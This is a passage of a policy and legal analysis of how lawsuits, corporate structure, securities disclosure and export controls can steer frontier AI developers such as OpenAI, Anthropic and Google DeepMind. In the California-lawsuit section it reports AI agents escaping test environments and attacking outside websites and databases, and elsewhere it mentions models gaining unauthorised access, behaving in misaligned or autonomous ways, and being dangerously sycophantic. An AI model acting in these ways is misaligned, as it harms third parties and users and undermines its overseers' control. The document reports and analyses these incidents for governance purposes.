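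Consumer-protection law covers unfair or deceptive business practices. A state can usually sue under it without proving that anyone was injured, so the state can act on conduct that has only put people at risk. The law can also make a voluntary safety promise enforceable. If a company falsely tells customers that it constantly monitors its models, the statement itself may break the law.

### The suits over users' deaths

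In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman over the suicide of their teenage son Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had given him instructions. Seven more suits followed in California that November on behalf of teenagers and adults, some of whom had died. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the claimants accuse OpenAI of knowingly releasing its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (too ready to agree with users).

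Plaintiffs use claims about testing to try to prove breach. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a user's lawyers allege that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of tests into a week. A jury that believed this could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had been careless.

Causation is harder to prove. In November 2025 OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death, arguing that he had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. A person in crisis is usually under several pressures, so the jury would have to decide whether the chatbot was a substantial factor. Saved conversations help both sides because they record what the model told the user over weeks or months.

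A case against OpenAI can be stronger if the company ignored a warning. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes the case of a woman who alleges that she reported a dangerous user and that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing. She claims negligence, defective design, failure to warn and unfair competition.

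Florida also sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, with ten claims that include negligence, product liability, deception and public nuisance. It wants to hold Altman personally liable, which could influence an executive more than a fine on his company would. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 for each violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that by mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot.

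These cases have already made it expensive for companies to ignore chatbot safety. They are less relevant to severe risks, because they involve a finished product, an identifiable user and a record of what happened. Someone injured by a weapon that a criminal built with a model's help might never find out which model was used.

### California's case

California sued both the company and the nonprofit on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two main arguments. The first is that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight that it did not provide. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that the whole community shares.

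The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models during experiments, knowing that they can behave deceptively and destructively. It also cites other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on foreign government health databases. The state further accuses OpenAI of failing to provide the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

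OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is partly true, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But a company can follow its industry's common practice and still not be careful enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not equipping their tugs with radios that would have warned of a storm, even though few tugs had them.

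The deception claim looks stronger than the nuisance claim. California can compare OpenAI's promises with the company's incident reports, and it doesn't have to show that a particular customer lost money. Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. California courts have applied it to companies that promoted lead paint, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to a maker of opioid painkillers.

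The penalties depend heavily on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each one. If the court counted 80 losses of control, the total would be

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted a million Californians who had seen a misleading promise, each defendant could owe up to $2.5 billion. The larger kind of count is possible. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, based largely on the number of marketing communications.

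The same law would be much harder to use against a public university. A California appeals court ruled in 2000 that the University of California was not a "person" who could be sued under the Unfair Competition Law, and public bodies are often immune from other claims.

#### What a court can order

California also wants an injunction, a court order that could require OpenAI to isolate its tests, monitor all of them and report escapes to the state. The court could appoint an independent expert to check compliance and punish violations as contempt. This would make OpenAI's voluntary safeguards legally binding.

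The state has also asked for OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations. Under nuisance law, a court can make a defendant pay to remove the danger it created, as one did with the lead paint companies. OpenAI keeps its leading models on its own servers, so an injunction could still apply to them after release.

Judges know little about containing AI agents, so they would depend on experts, many of whom work in the industry. An order specific enough to enforce could be out of date within a year. An order requiring outside testing and quick reporting of escapes would probably last longer than one prescribing particular software.

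### How well liability works as a safety lever

Holding a developer liable requires no new agency or law, and claimants do not depend on the developer's goodwill. Lawsuits also entitle them to documents and sworn testimony, such as Kolter's.

OpenAI can pay large damages. Not For Private Gain values the nonprofit's stake in the company alone at close to $200 billion. The threat of damages would deter a small spin-out much less, because it could train a dangerous model and go bankrupt after the first large judgment. Even OpenAI could not compensate everyone after a catastrophe that killed many thousands of people. Once expected damages exceed what a company owns, its owners lose no more money if the accident is worse.

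The main weakness of lawsuits is that they are slow. California sued over the attack after four months, which is quick for a complex case, but OpenAI had released Astra by then. The lead paint litigation began in 2000 and ended in a settlement in 2019. A judge can issue a temporary order before trial, but the state has to show early on that it is likely to win or that waiting would do serious harm.

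The prospect of a lawsuit can also make developers secretive, because a plaintiff may use a frank internal memo about a risk as their best evidence, or a clear safety promise as the basis of a deception claim.

### Ball's alternative

The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that courts are poorly suited to setting safety rules for AI, because judges and juries decide one case at a time, after harm has occurred, and with limited technical knowledge. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes replacing part of the threat of lawsuits with government-licensed private oversight.

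A public commission would license private organisations with technical expertise and independence from the industry. Each would publish safety and security standards and audit the developers that chose to join. Certification would protect a developer from tort claims (lawsuits over harm, such as negligence suits) when customers misused its models. The developer would lose that protection if it broke the standards or behaved recklessly or deceitfully. The commission could withdraw the licence of an organisation that ignored violations.

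This would give OpenAI a financial reason to accept regular outside checks. An auditor that visited every year might have noticed in May or June 2026 that OpenAI's monitors did not cover its hacking tests. METR's researchers arrived only after the attack and could not require OpenAI to change anything. Ball's auditors would be able to withdraw something of value.

The protection would not have covered the attack, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out and no customer was involved. It is less clear whether it would cover the suits over deaths. OpenAI says Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, so it might claim the protection, while his parents would reply that the product was defective. Lawmakers would have to define misuse carefully, or the protection could block many of the strongest claims against chatbot companies.

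Developers would also choose and pay their own overseers, which would create a conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies competed for fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and gave high ratings to many that later failed. The commission could punish a lax overseer, but it would need enough expertise to recognise one. Assigning overseers to developers would reduce the conflict, but it would also remove some of the competition that Ball hopes will improve standards.

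Victims could also be left without compensation, because the developer would be protected and the person who misused the model may have no money. When the United States limited lawsuits against childhood vaccine manufacturers in 1986, it also created a compensation fund paid for by a tax on each dose. An AI scheme could similarly fund compensation by charging certified developers.

Ball's bargain also depends on the liability it would limit, because a developer that doesn't expect to lose in court has little reason to seek certification. If California and the families win, certification will look much more attractive to OpenAI. A legislature could keep more of the deterrent by capping the damages a certified developer owes instead of abolishing them, and by still letting states seek injunctions.

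## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: a listed startup and a division of a conglomerate

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, while investors can buy into Google DeepMind only through its parent, Alphabet. Founders hold just over half the general votes at both Anthropic and Alphabet, so ordinary shareholders can't outvote them to impose a safety rule. The companies differ more in what they have to disclose. Anthropic had to describe its risks at length and is legally liable for what it wrote, whereas Alphabet can report on its whole group without saying much about Google DeepMind.

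### Who controls Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Like OpenAI's business, it is a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it, so state attorneys general can't use charity law to bargain over its structure. Anthropic relies instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company.

The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Investors bought 1.127 billion of them at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). The table shows how the five classes of shares divide control. It is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, and Vonk's *Anthropic goes public* (2026).

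| Holder | General votes | Role in choosing the seven directors |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four |
| The seven co-founders, through a joint company | 50.1% | Normally decide the other three |
| Public investors | One per share | Normally can't change the result |
| Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None | None |
| Employees, through a special class | Only on a few matters | Can decide a dispute over one of the trust's four seats |

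The trust's majority is less secure than it looks, because the trust has an uncontested choice over only three of the seven board seats. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports that the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one designated seat and send the decision to a vote of employees. The committee can do the same if the trust removes that director without alleging misconduct.

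Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". Amodei can therefore help to contest the appointment of someone who is supposed to supervise her.

The trust has also weakened its own position by leaving one of its board seats vacant from May until at least late October, when the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the company's charter before the listing let the chief executive break a tie. Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother, would therefore have had the deciding vote on any issue that split the board along those lines.

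Even with all its seats filled, the trust has no authority over strategy or day-to-day management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Before the listing, Anthropic had to warn the trust of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, adds that the trust could block some important decisions, though its terms were still secret four days before the filing. To stop an ordinary release, the trustees would probably have to persuade the directors or replace them. OpenAI's safety committee has a stronger formal power because it can halt a release directly.

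The trustees choose their own successors. In October the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health expert; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who works on national security; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reasonably describes the trust as better suited to good governance in general than to AI safety. The trustees are independent of investors, but nobody outside the company can remove them for neglecting safety.

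The founders keep their 50.1% until fewer than three of them remain in their joint company. If they can't agree on how to vote, their shares follow the votes of the public shareholders. Once their special share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, making it harder for a new investor to take over the board quickly.

### Who can enforce the public benefit

Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. An investor therefore can't sue them merely for failing to maximise profits, which protects directors who delay a profitable model for safety reasons.

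ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors had to accept it because of their duty to shareholders, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken the public's interest into account.

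The law does much less to force reluctant directors to put safety first. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, that is

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100 shares

A wealthy campaigner or a few pension funds could easily buy this many shares. But the directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. A court would rarely find that a decision to release a useful model failed this test. Someone harmed by Claude who owns no shares can't sue under this rule, though ordinary liability law still applies.

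Delaware also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its purpose and the people it affects. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's disclosures on these points describe its efforts more than its results. The company has wide freedom to choose how it measures success, and the report gives the public no power to reject its assessment.

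### The risks Anthropic disclosed

A company that sells shares to the public must describe the main risks to the investment. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic used 69,800 words to do so, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Several of Anthropic's disclosures concern severe risks, but length alone is weak evidence of candour because lawyers add warnings to protect a company from lawsuits.

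The first risk Anthropic lists for investors is that its models have already behaved in unintended, misaligned or autonomous ways and may do so again, even taking harmful actions that nobody requested. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, also reports a warning that the models may develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic also told investors that bad actors might use AI to build deadly weapons, and that a serious accident at another developer could hurt its business.

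In their letter in the prospectus, the founders commit to keeping Claude free of advertising because they worry that advertising revenue would create pressure to keep users engaged. They also reserve the right to move more slowly for safety, even if the company loses customers. As an example, they cite a model they initially held back from wide release because it was too good at hacking.

Anthropic reserves the right to slow down but does not promise to do so. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that the company will give outside evaluators access to its work but won't slow the development of frontier models on its own. Anthropic also treats the use of AI to build better AI as central to its business, and says it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. An investor who read both parts could reasonably expect Anthropic to delay a release occasionally but to keep competing to build frontier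 models.

The company warned that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation". The threat of lawsuits can discourage frankness, as in OpenAI's case, but prospectus rules encourage it, because a company can also be sued for leaving out a known danger.

Chakravorti objects that the prospectus covers harm to other people only when it might cost Anthropic money. If workers lose a skill by relying on AI, for example, that loss may never cost the company anything. He proposes adding a "Public Risk Statement" that would set out the harms to everyone else. This would fit Anthropic's legal form well, but Delaware law doesn't require it, and investors who lost no money would have no claim if it were wrong.

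### What happens if a prospectus is misleading

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews a prospectus before a company can sell shares, but it doesn't vouch for the prospectus's accuracy or judge whether the company's product is safe. The cover of Anthropic's filing carries a standard notice to this effect. Enforcement mostly comes later, from the SEC or investors.

Investors' strongest claim comes from Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. They must show that the prospectus misstated something important or left out something needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company lied on purpose. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by proving they investigated carefully, but the company can't.

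Damages are broadly the fall from the price an investor paid, up to the offer price, to the price at which they sold the shares or their value when they sued. The company pays less if it proves that something else caused the fall. For Anthropic's offering, the theoretical maximum is

1.127 billion × $83 ≈ $93.5 billion

if the shares became worthless and every buyer could claim. That is more than 90,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's frontier AI law. A safety statement that Anthropic puts in a prospectus is therefore far riskier to get wrong than the same statement in a state filing.

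A company can mislead investors by describing a danger as possible when it has already happened. Facebook warned that someone might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so, and in 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue over the warning. Anthropic reduced its exposure to such lawsuits by admitting that its models had already misbehaved, though a court could still ask whether it had left out an especially serious incident.

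Vague statements are much safer for a company than precise ones. Courts usually treat a claim like "we are a deeply responsible company" as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. A precise claim, such as that the company ran a named test before every release, can be false. Securities law therefore encourages vagueness, as do the state rules on safety frameworks.

After the listing, Anthropic has to publish quarterly and annual reports and disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. This rule mainly concerns breaches that endanger the company's own systems or information, so it could cover the theft of Claude's weights but might not cover an attack by Claude on somebody else's computers. Like the Hong Kong rules that applied to Zhipu, US securities law protects only investors, who could recover nothing for a harm that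 left the share price unchanged.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

DeepMind was a London startup until Google bought it in 2014. Its founders asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale, but Google never published a list of the members.

The founders then spent years negotiating for more legal independence. Parmy Olson (2021), in *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, reported that one idea was a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. The founders argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021, and a board made up mostly of senior Google executives continued to review DeepMind's work.

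DeepMind's founders were asking for legal independence similar to what Anthropic's founders later gave themselves, but they had less bargaining power because Google already owned DeepMind and paid for its research. In its 2019 accounts, DeepMind reported a loss of £477 million and said its parent had written off about £1.1 billion of its debt. A laboratory that wants legal independence needs to secure it before it sells itself or have another source of funding.

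DeepMind's health work had already shown how easily a parent company can remove a check on its subsidiary. In 2016 DeepMind appointed outside reviewers for this work, who could question staff and publish their criticism. Google took over the health team in 2018, and the panel ended. No law required Google to keep it, even though the work used hospital patients' records.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. Much of Google's business now depends on the combined laboratory's Gemini models, so separating the laboratory from Google would be far harder than in 2021.

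### What Alphabet must disclose about one laboratory

Alphabet has three classes of shares, which carry one vote, ten votes and no votes each. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the ten-vote shares, which give them just over half of all votes. In 2024 a shareholder proposal for a report on misinformation from generative AI won about 18% of the vote. Even if the founders cast all of their roughly 51% against it, the proposal won only about 37% of the remaining votes (18 ÷ 49), so founder control was not the only reason it failed.

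The founders of Anthropic and Alphabet hold similar majorities at their companies' shareholder meetings. Page and Brin can also elect Alphabet's whole board, while Anthropic's founders share that power with the trust.

US rules require a listed company to report separately on its main business segments. Alphabet's segments are Google's consumer services, Google Cloud and a collection of smaller ventures. Alphabet puts much of the shared cost of developing general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", together with other central expenses. Investors therefore can't tell from these reports how much Google DeepMind spends, let alone how much it spends on safety. DeepMind's British company has to file its own accounts, but these cover its finances and staff, not the risks of Gemini.

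Larger companies can also disclose less, because a company generally has to disclose a fact only if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A safety failure that cost $1 billion would equal 3% of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026, but only 0.3% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of $350 billion. Anthropic's lawyers would probably advise disclosure, while Alphabet's could more easily argue that the loss was too small to matter.

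The argument doesn't always succeed, because reputation counts as well as the direct cost. In 2018 Google discovered a flaw that had exposed the personal data of up to 500,000 users of its social network, Google+. Alphabet told investors in two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. A serious Gemini incident could lead to a similar case, but only if Alphabet's silence made something it had said misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not count as fraud under the main rule investors use after an offering.

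### The late Gemini 2.5 model card

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports safety tests. Google initially said that no card was due because the release was experimental. It published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a longer technical report later.

That August, 60 British lawmakers from several parties signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made in Seoul. They wanted Google to define deployment, publish safety reports by a fixed deadline and disclose which outsiders had tested a model and when. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

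The lawmakers couldn't compel anything with a letter. A parliamentary committee could have gone further by calling Google DeepMind's executives as witnesses, which is easier because the laboratory is based in London.

Google has since published more. In September 2025 it extended its safety framework to cover models that might resist attempts to direct or shut them down. That November it released Gemini 3 Pro with a model card and a separate report on severe risks. The protest may have contributed, and so may California's SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and since January 2026 it has required transparency reports when models are released. All of the law's duties apply to Google DeepMind because its parent's revenue counts toward the law's revenue threshold.

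SB 53 may not fully close the gap that Google used. Under the law, sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as "deploying" it, so a company might describe a public preview as a test. This would be hard to defend if millions of people were using the model for ordinary work.

### Does corporate form explain transparency?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies in December 2025 on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses its training data, computing power, risk tests and the effects of its products. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies. Some companies submitted information themselves, and the researchers compiled it from public sources for others.

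The average score fell from 58 to 41 in a year, but the researchers had changed the companies and indicators, so the drop exaggerates any real decline. IBM led with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic received 46 and Google 41. The researchers attribute the variation to each company's priorities, and grouping the scores by corporate form supports that explanation.

| Kind of company | Scores | Average |
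|---|---|---|
| Large listed groups | IBM 95, Google 41, Amazon 39, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | 46 |
| Privately held startups at the time | Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Anthropic 46, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 37 |

Without IBM, the listed groups' average falls to 34, below the startups' average. The range of scores within each kind of company is several times larger than the gap between the two averages. Public benefit corporations don't clearly do better either, since Anthropic and OpenAI were 11 points apart and both scored below two ordinary startups.

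This suggests that corporate form leaves managers much freedom to decide how open to be. Form may still have an effect, because 13 companies are too few to rule one out, and IBM and Writer mainly sell to businesses, which may demand more documentation. The index measures disclosure, not safety. Anthropic's score predates its prospectus, so a later comparison could show whether a listing raises it.

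### Would shareholders make a developer safer?

Shareholders have reason to want some kinds of safety, because they lose money when a model leaks customers' data, leads to lawsuits or drives away business customers. Large funds also own shares in most of the economy, so a cyberattack that damaged thousands of companies would hurt them even if Anthropic profited. In theory, such funds should want a developer to accept lower profits in return for a lower risk of disaster.

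The same investors also reward speed. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in one day, after its Bard chatbot made a factual error in an advertisement and investors worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft. A manager could learn from this to check a chatbot's answers or to catch up faster, but neither lesson has much to do with biological weapons. Successful safety measures often have no visible result for investors to react to.

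Anthropic's investors can't outvote its founders, but money gives some of them influence in other ways. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets. A revenue target works like a funding condition, except that it penalizes Anthropic for moving slowly. Google also bought about $10 billion of shares at the listing, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. That makes Google a shareholder without votes, as well as a supplier and a competitor.

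Anthropic's spending plans add to the pressure. Mowshowitz estimates its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The listing and a concurrent private share sale raised about $117 billion after costs, or around one-seventh of that. Anthropic has to keep growing to pay the rest, and a long pause could make lenders and suppliers nervous well before any shareholder could vote. A low share price would also make it more expensive to raise money and pay staff in shares.

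On the other hand, $117 billion in cash could let Anthropic survive a delayed release that would ruin a smaller startup, and Alphabet can pay for a delay out of its advertising profits. Both have more room to be careful than a company like Zhipu, which had enough money for about two years. Whether they use that room depends on the people in charge. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

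#### The pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's original safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, argued that stopping while others carried on would help nobody. The new policy relies more on regular public reports about risk.

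Kaplan's argument has some force, because the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its place. But a promise to stop only when competitors also stop gives a company no reason to stop first. The founders were already well protected from investors when they changed the policy nine months before the listing, so shareholder votes can't explain the change, and such protection does not shield a company from competitors.

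On 18 November, the day Anthropic set its share price, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February change. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

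Anthropic has long answered this kind of criticism by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier. In their letter, the founders say the company exists largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. This argument could justify building frontier models, but it could also justify almost any increase in speed, because there will always be a competitor to stay ahead of. It would be more convincing if Anthropic said in advance what evidence would make it stop.

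The statement did not stop the sale. Anthropic had expected to sell its shares at $70 to $78 and sold them at $83. Investors had little time to react to the statement, but they had had three weeks to read the prospectus, and they bought the shares even though the company warned in it of ["catastrophic or existential risks to humanity"] (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

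### The order of 12 June

The US government has acted against Anthropic more forcefully than any shareholder could. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July.

The US Commerce Department's power to restrict exports of goods, software and technology for reasons of national security and foreign policy comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department can require a single company to get a licence by sending it a letter, without first publishing a rule. In 2022 it used such letters to restrict Nvidia's and AMD's sales of advanced chips to China.

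An export restriction can affect Americans too. Under the regulations, giving certain technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A company with foreign staff and millions of customers may find it easier to withdraw a model than to check everyone's nationality. Using a model through a website may not count as an export, since the user receives answers, not the weights. The department has traditionally treated access to a cloud computer as a service, not an export of the software on it.

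Anthropic could have made this argument in an appeal within the department or in court. But the 2018 Act exempts most export decisions from the law under which people normally challenge federal agencies. A company must instead argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, for example by restricting free speech. A customer who lost access to Claude would have an even weaker case. A lawsuit would probably have taken much longer than 19 days.

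The order clearly answers the four questions about a lever: the department holds the power, it can act when it sees a threat to national security, it can demand that a company stop supplying a model, and deliberate violations can lead to prison. The order can also take effect quickly. But it has no published safety standard that a developer could meet beforehand, and without one a government could use the same power to punish a company for its politics.

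Such an order would affect Google DeepMind differently, because many of its researchers work in London and an export restriction on Gemini's weights could separate them from their own model. But Alphabet could keep earning money from advertising while it argued with the government. Nearly all of Anthropic's income depends on Claude, so it would feel more pressure to comply quickly.

### The unpublished testing framework

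An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nonetheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. After what happened to Anthropic, a developer has good reason to treat a request as an instruction. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 when the government asked it to.

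The administration has not published the framework. Conner notes that it is therefore unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether participating developers can still share models with foreign governments. The last point matters for safety because Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models and publishes some of its findings. If the framework prevented such sharing, it would remove this outside check while adding a new one.

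In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). There may be good reasons to keep particular tests secret, since developers could train models to pass them and criminals could learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to the list of covered models, the deadline for a decision or the right of appeal. Unless the government publishes these details, outsiders can't tell whether it held back a model because the model was dangerous, and a smaller developer can't easily prepare for a review.

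### Could the government do this to a university?

Export controls cover far more kinds of AI developer than New York's AI law does. The regulations define a "person" to include non-profit organisations, governments and government agencies, and the Commerce Department has enforced them against universities. Princeton, a private university, agreed to pay $54,000 in 2021 for exporting animal pathogens without licences. The University of Massachusetts Lowell, a public one, accepted a suspended $100,000 penalty in 2013 over equipment it had sent to Pakistan. A state university's immunity from private lawsuits doesn't protect it from federal enforcement.

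Whether the regulations apply depends much more on publication than on the type of institution. They generally don't cover software and technology that anyone can obtain freely, or the results of basic research that the researchers intend to publish. A university that planned to release a model's weights to everyone could therefore argue that the department had no authority over them. A company that published its weights, such as Meta or Nvidia, could argue the same, although it might find it harder to call its work basic research before release. A university that sold access to a closed model would be in much the same position as Anthropic.

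The department could try to change the rules to cover dangerous open models. A university would probably challenge this as a restriction on free speech, and it would have a stronger case than a company selling a service, because publishing research is a familiar form of speech. The government would also have to act before publication, because it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded, whereas it could make Anthropic withdraw its models.

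A national laboratory is simpler to stop. Its contractor must follow export rules like any other company, but the Energy Department can also halt dangerous work under the laboratory's contract, without showing that anyone is exporting anything. If the Energy Department wanted the model and the Commerce Department objected, the president could settle the dispute. The government can therefore give an order easily, but the government making the decision also owns the laboratory.
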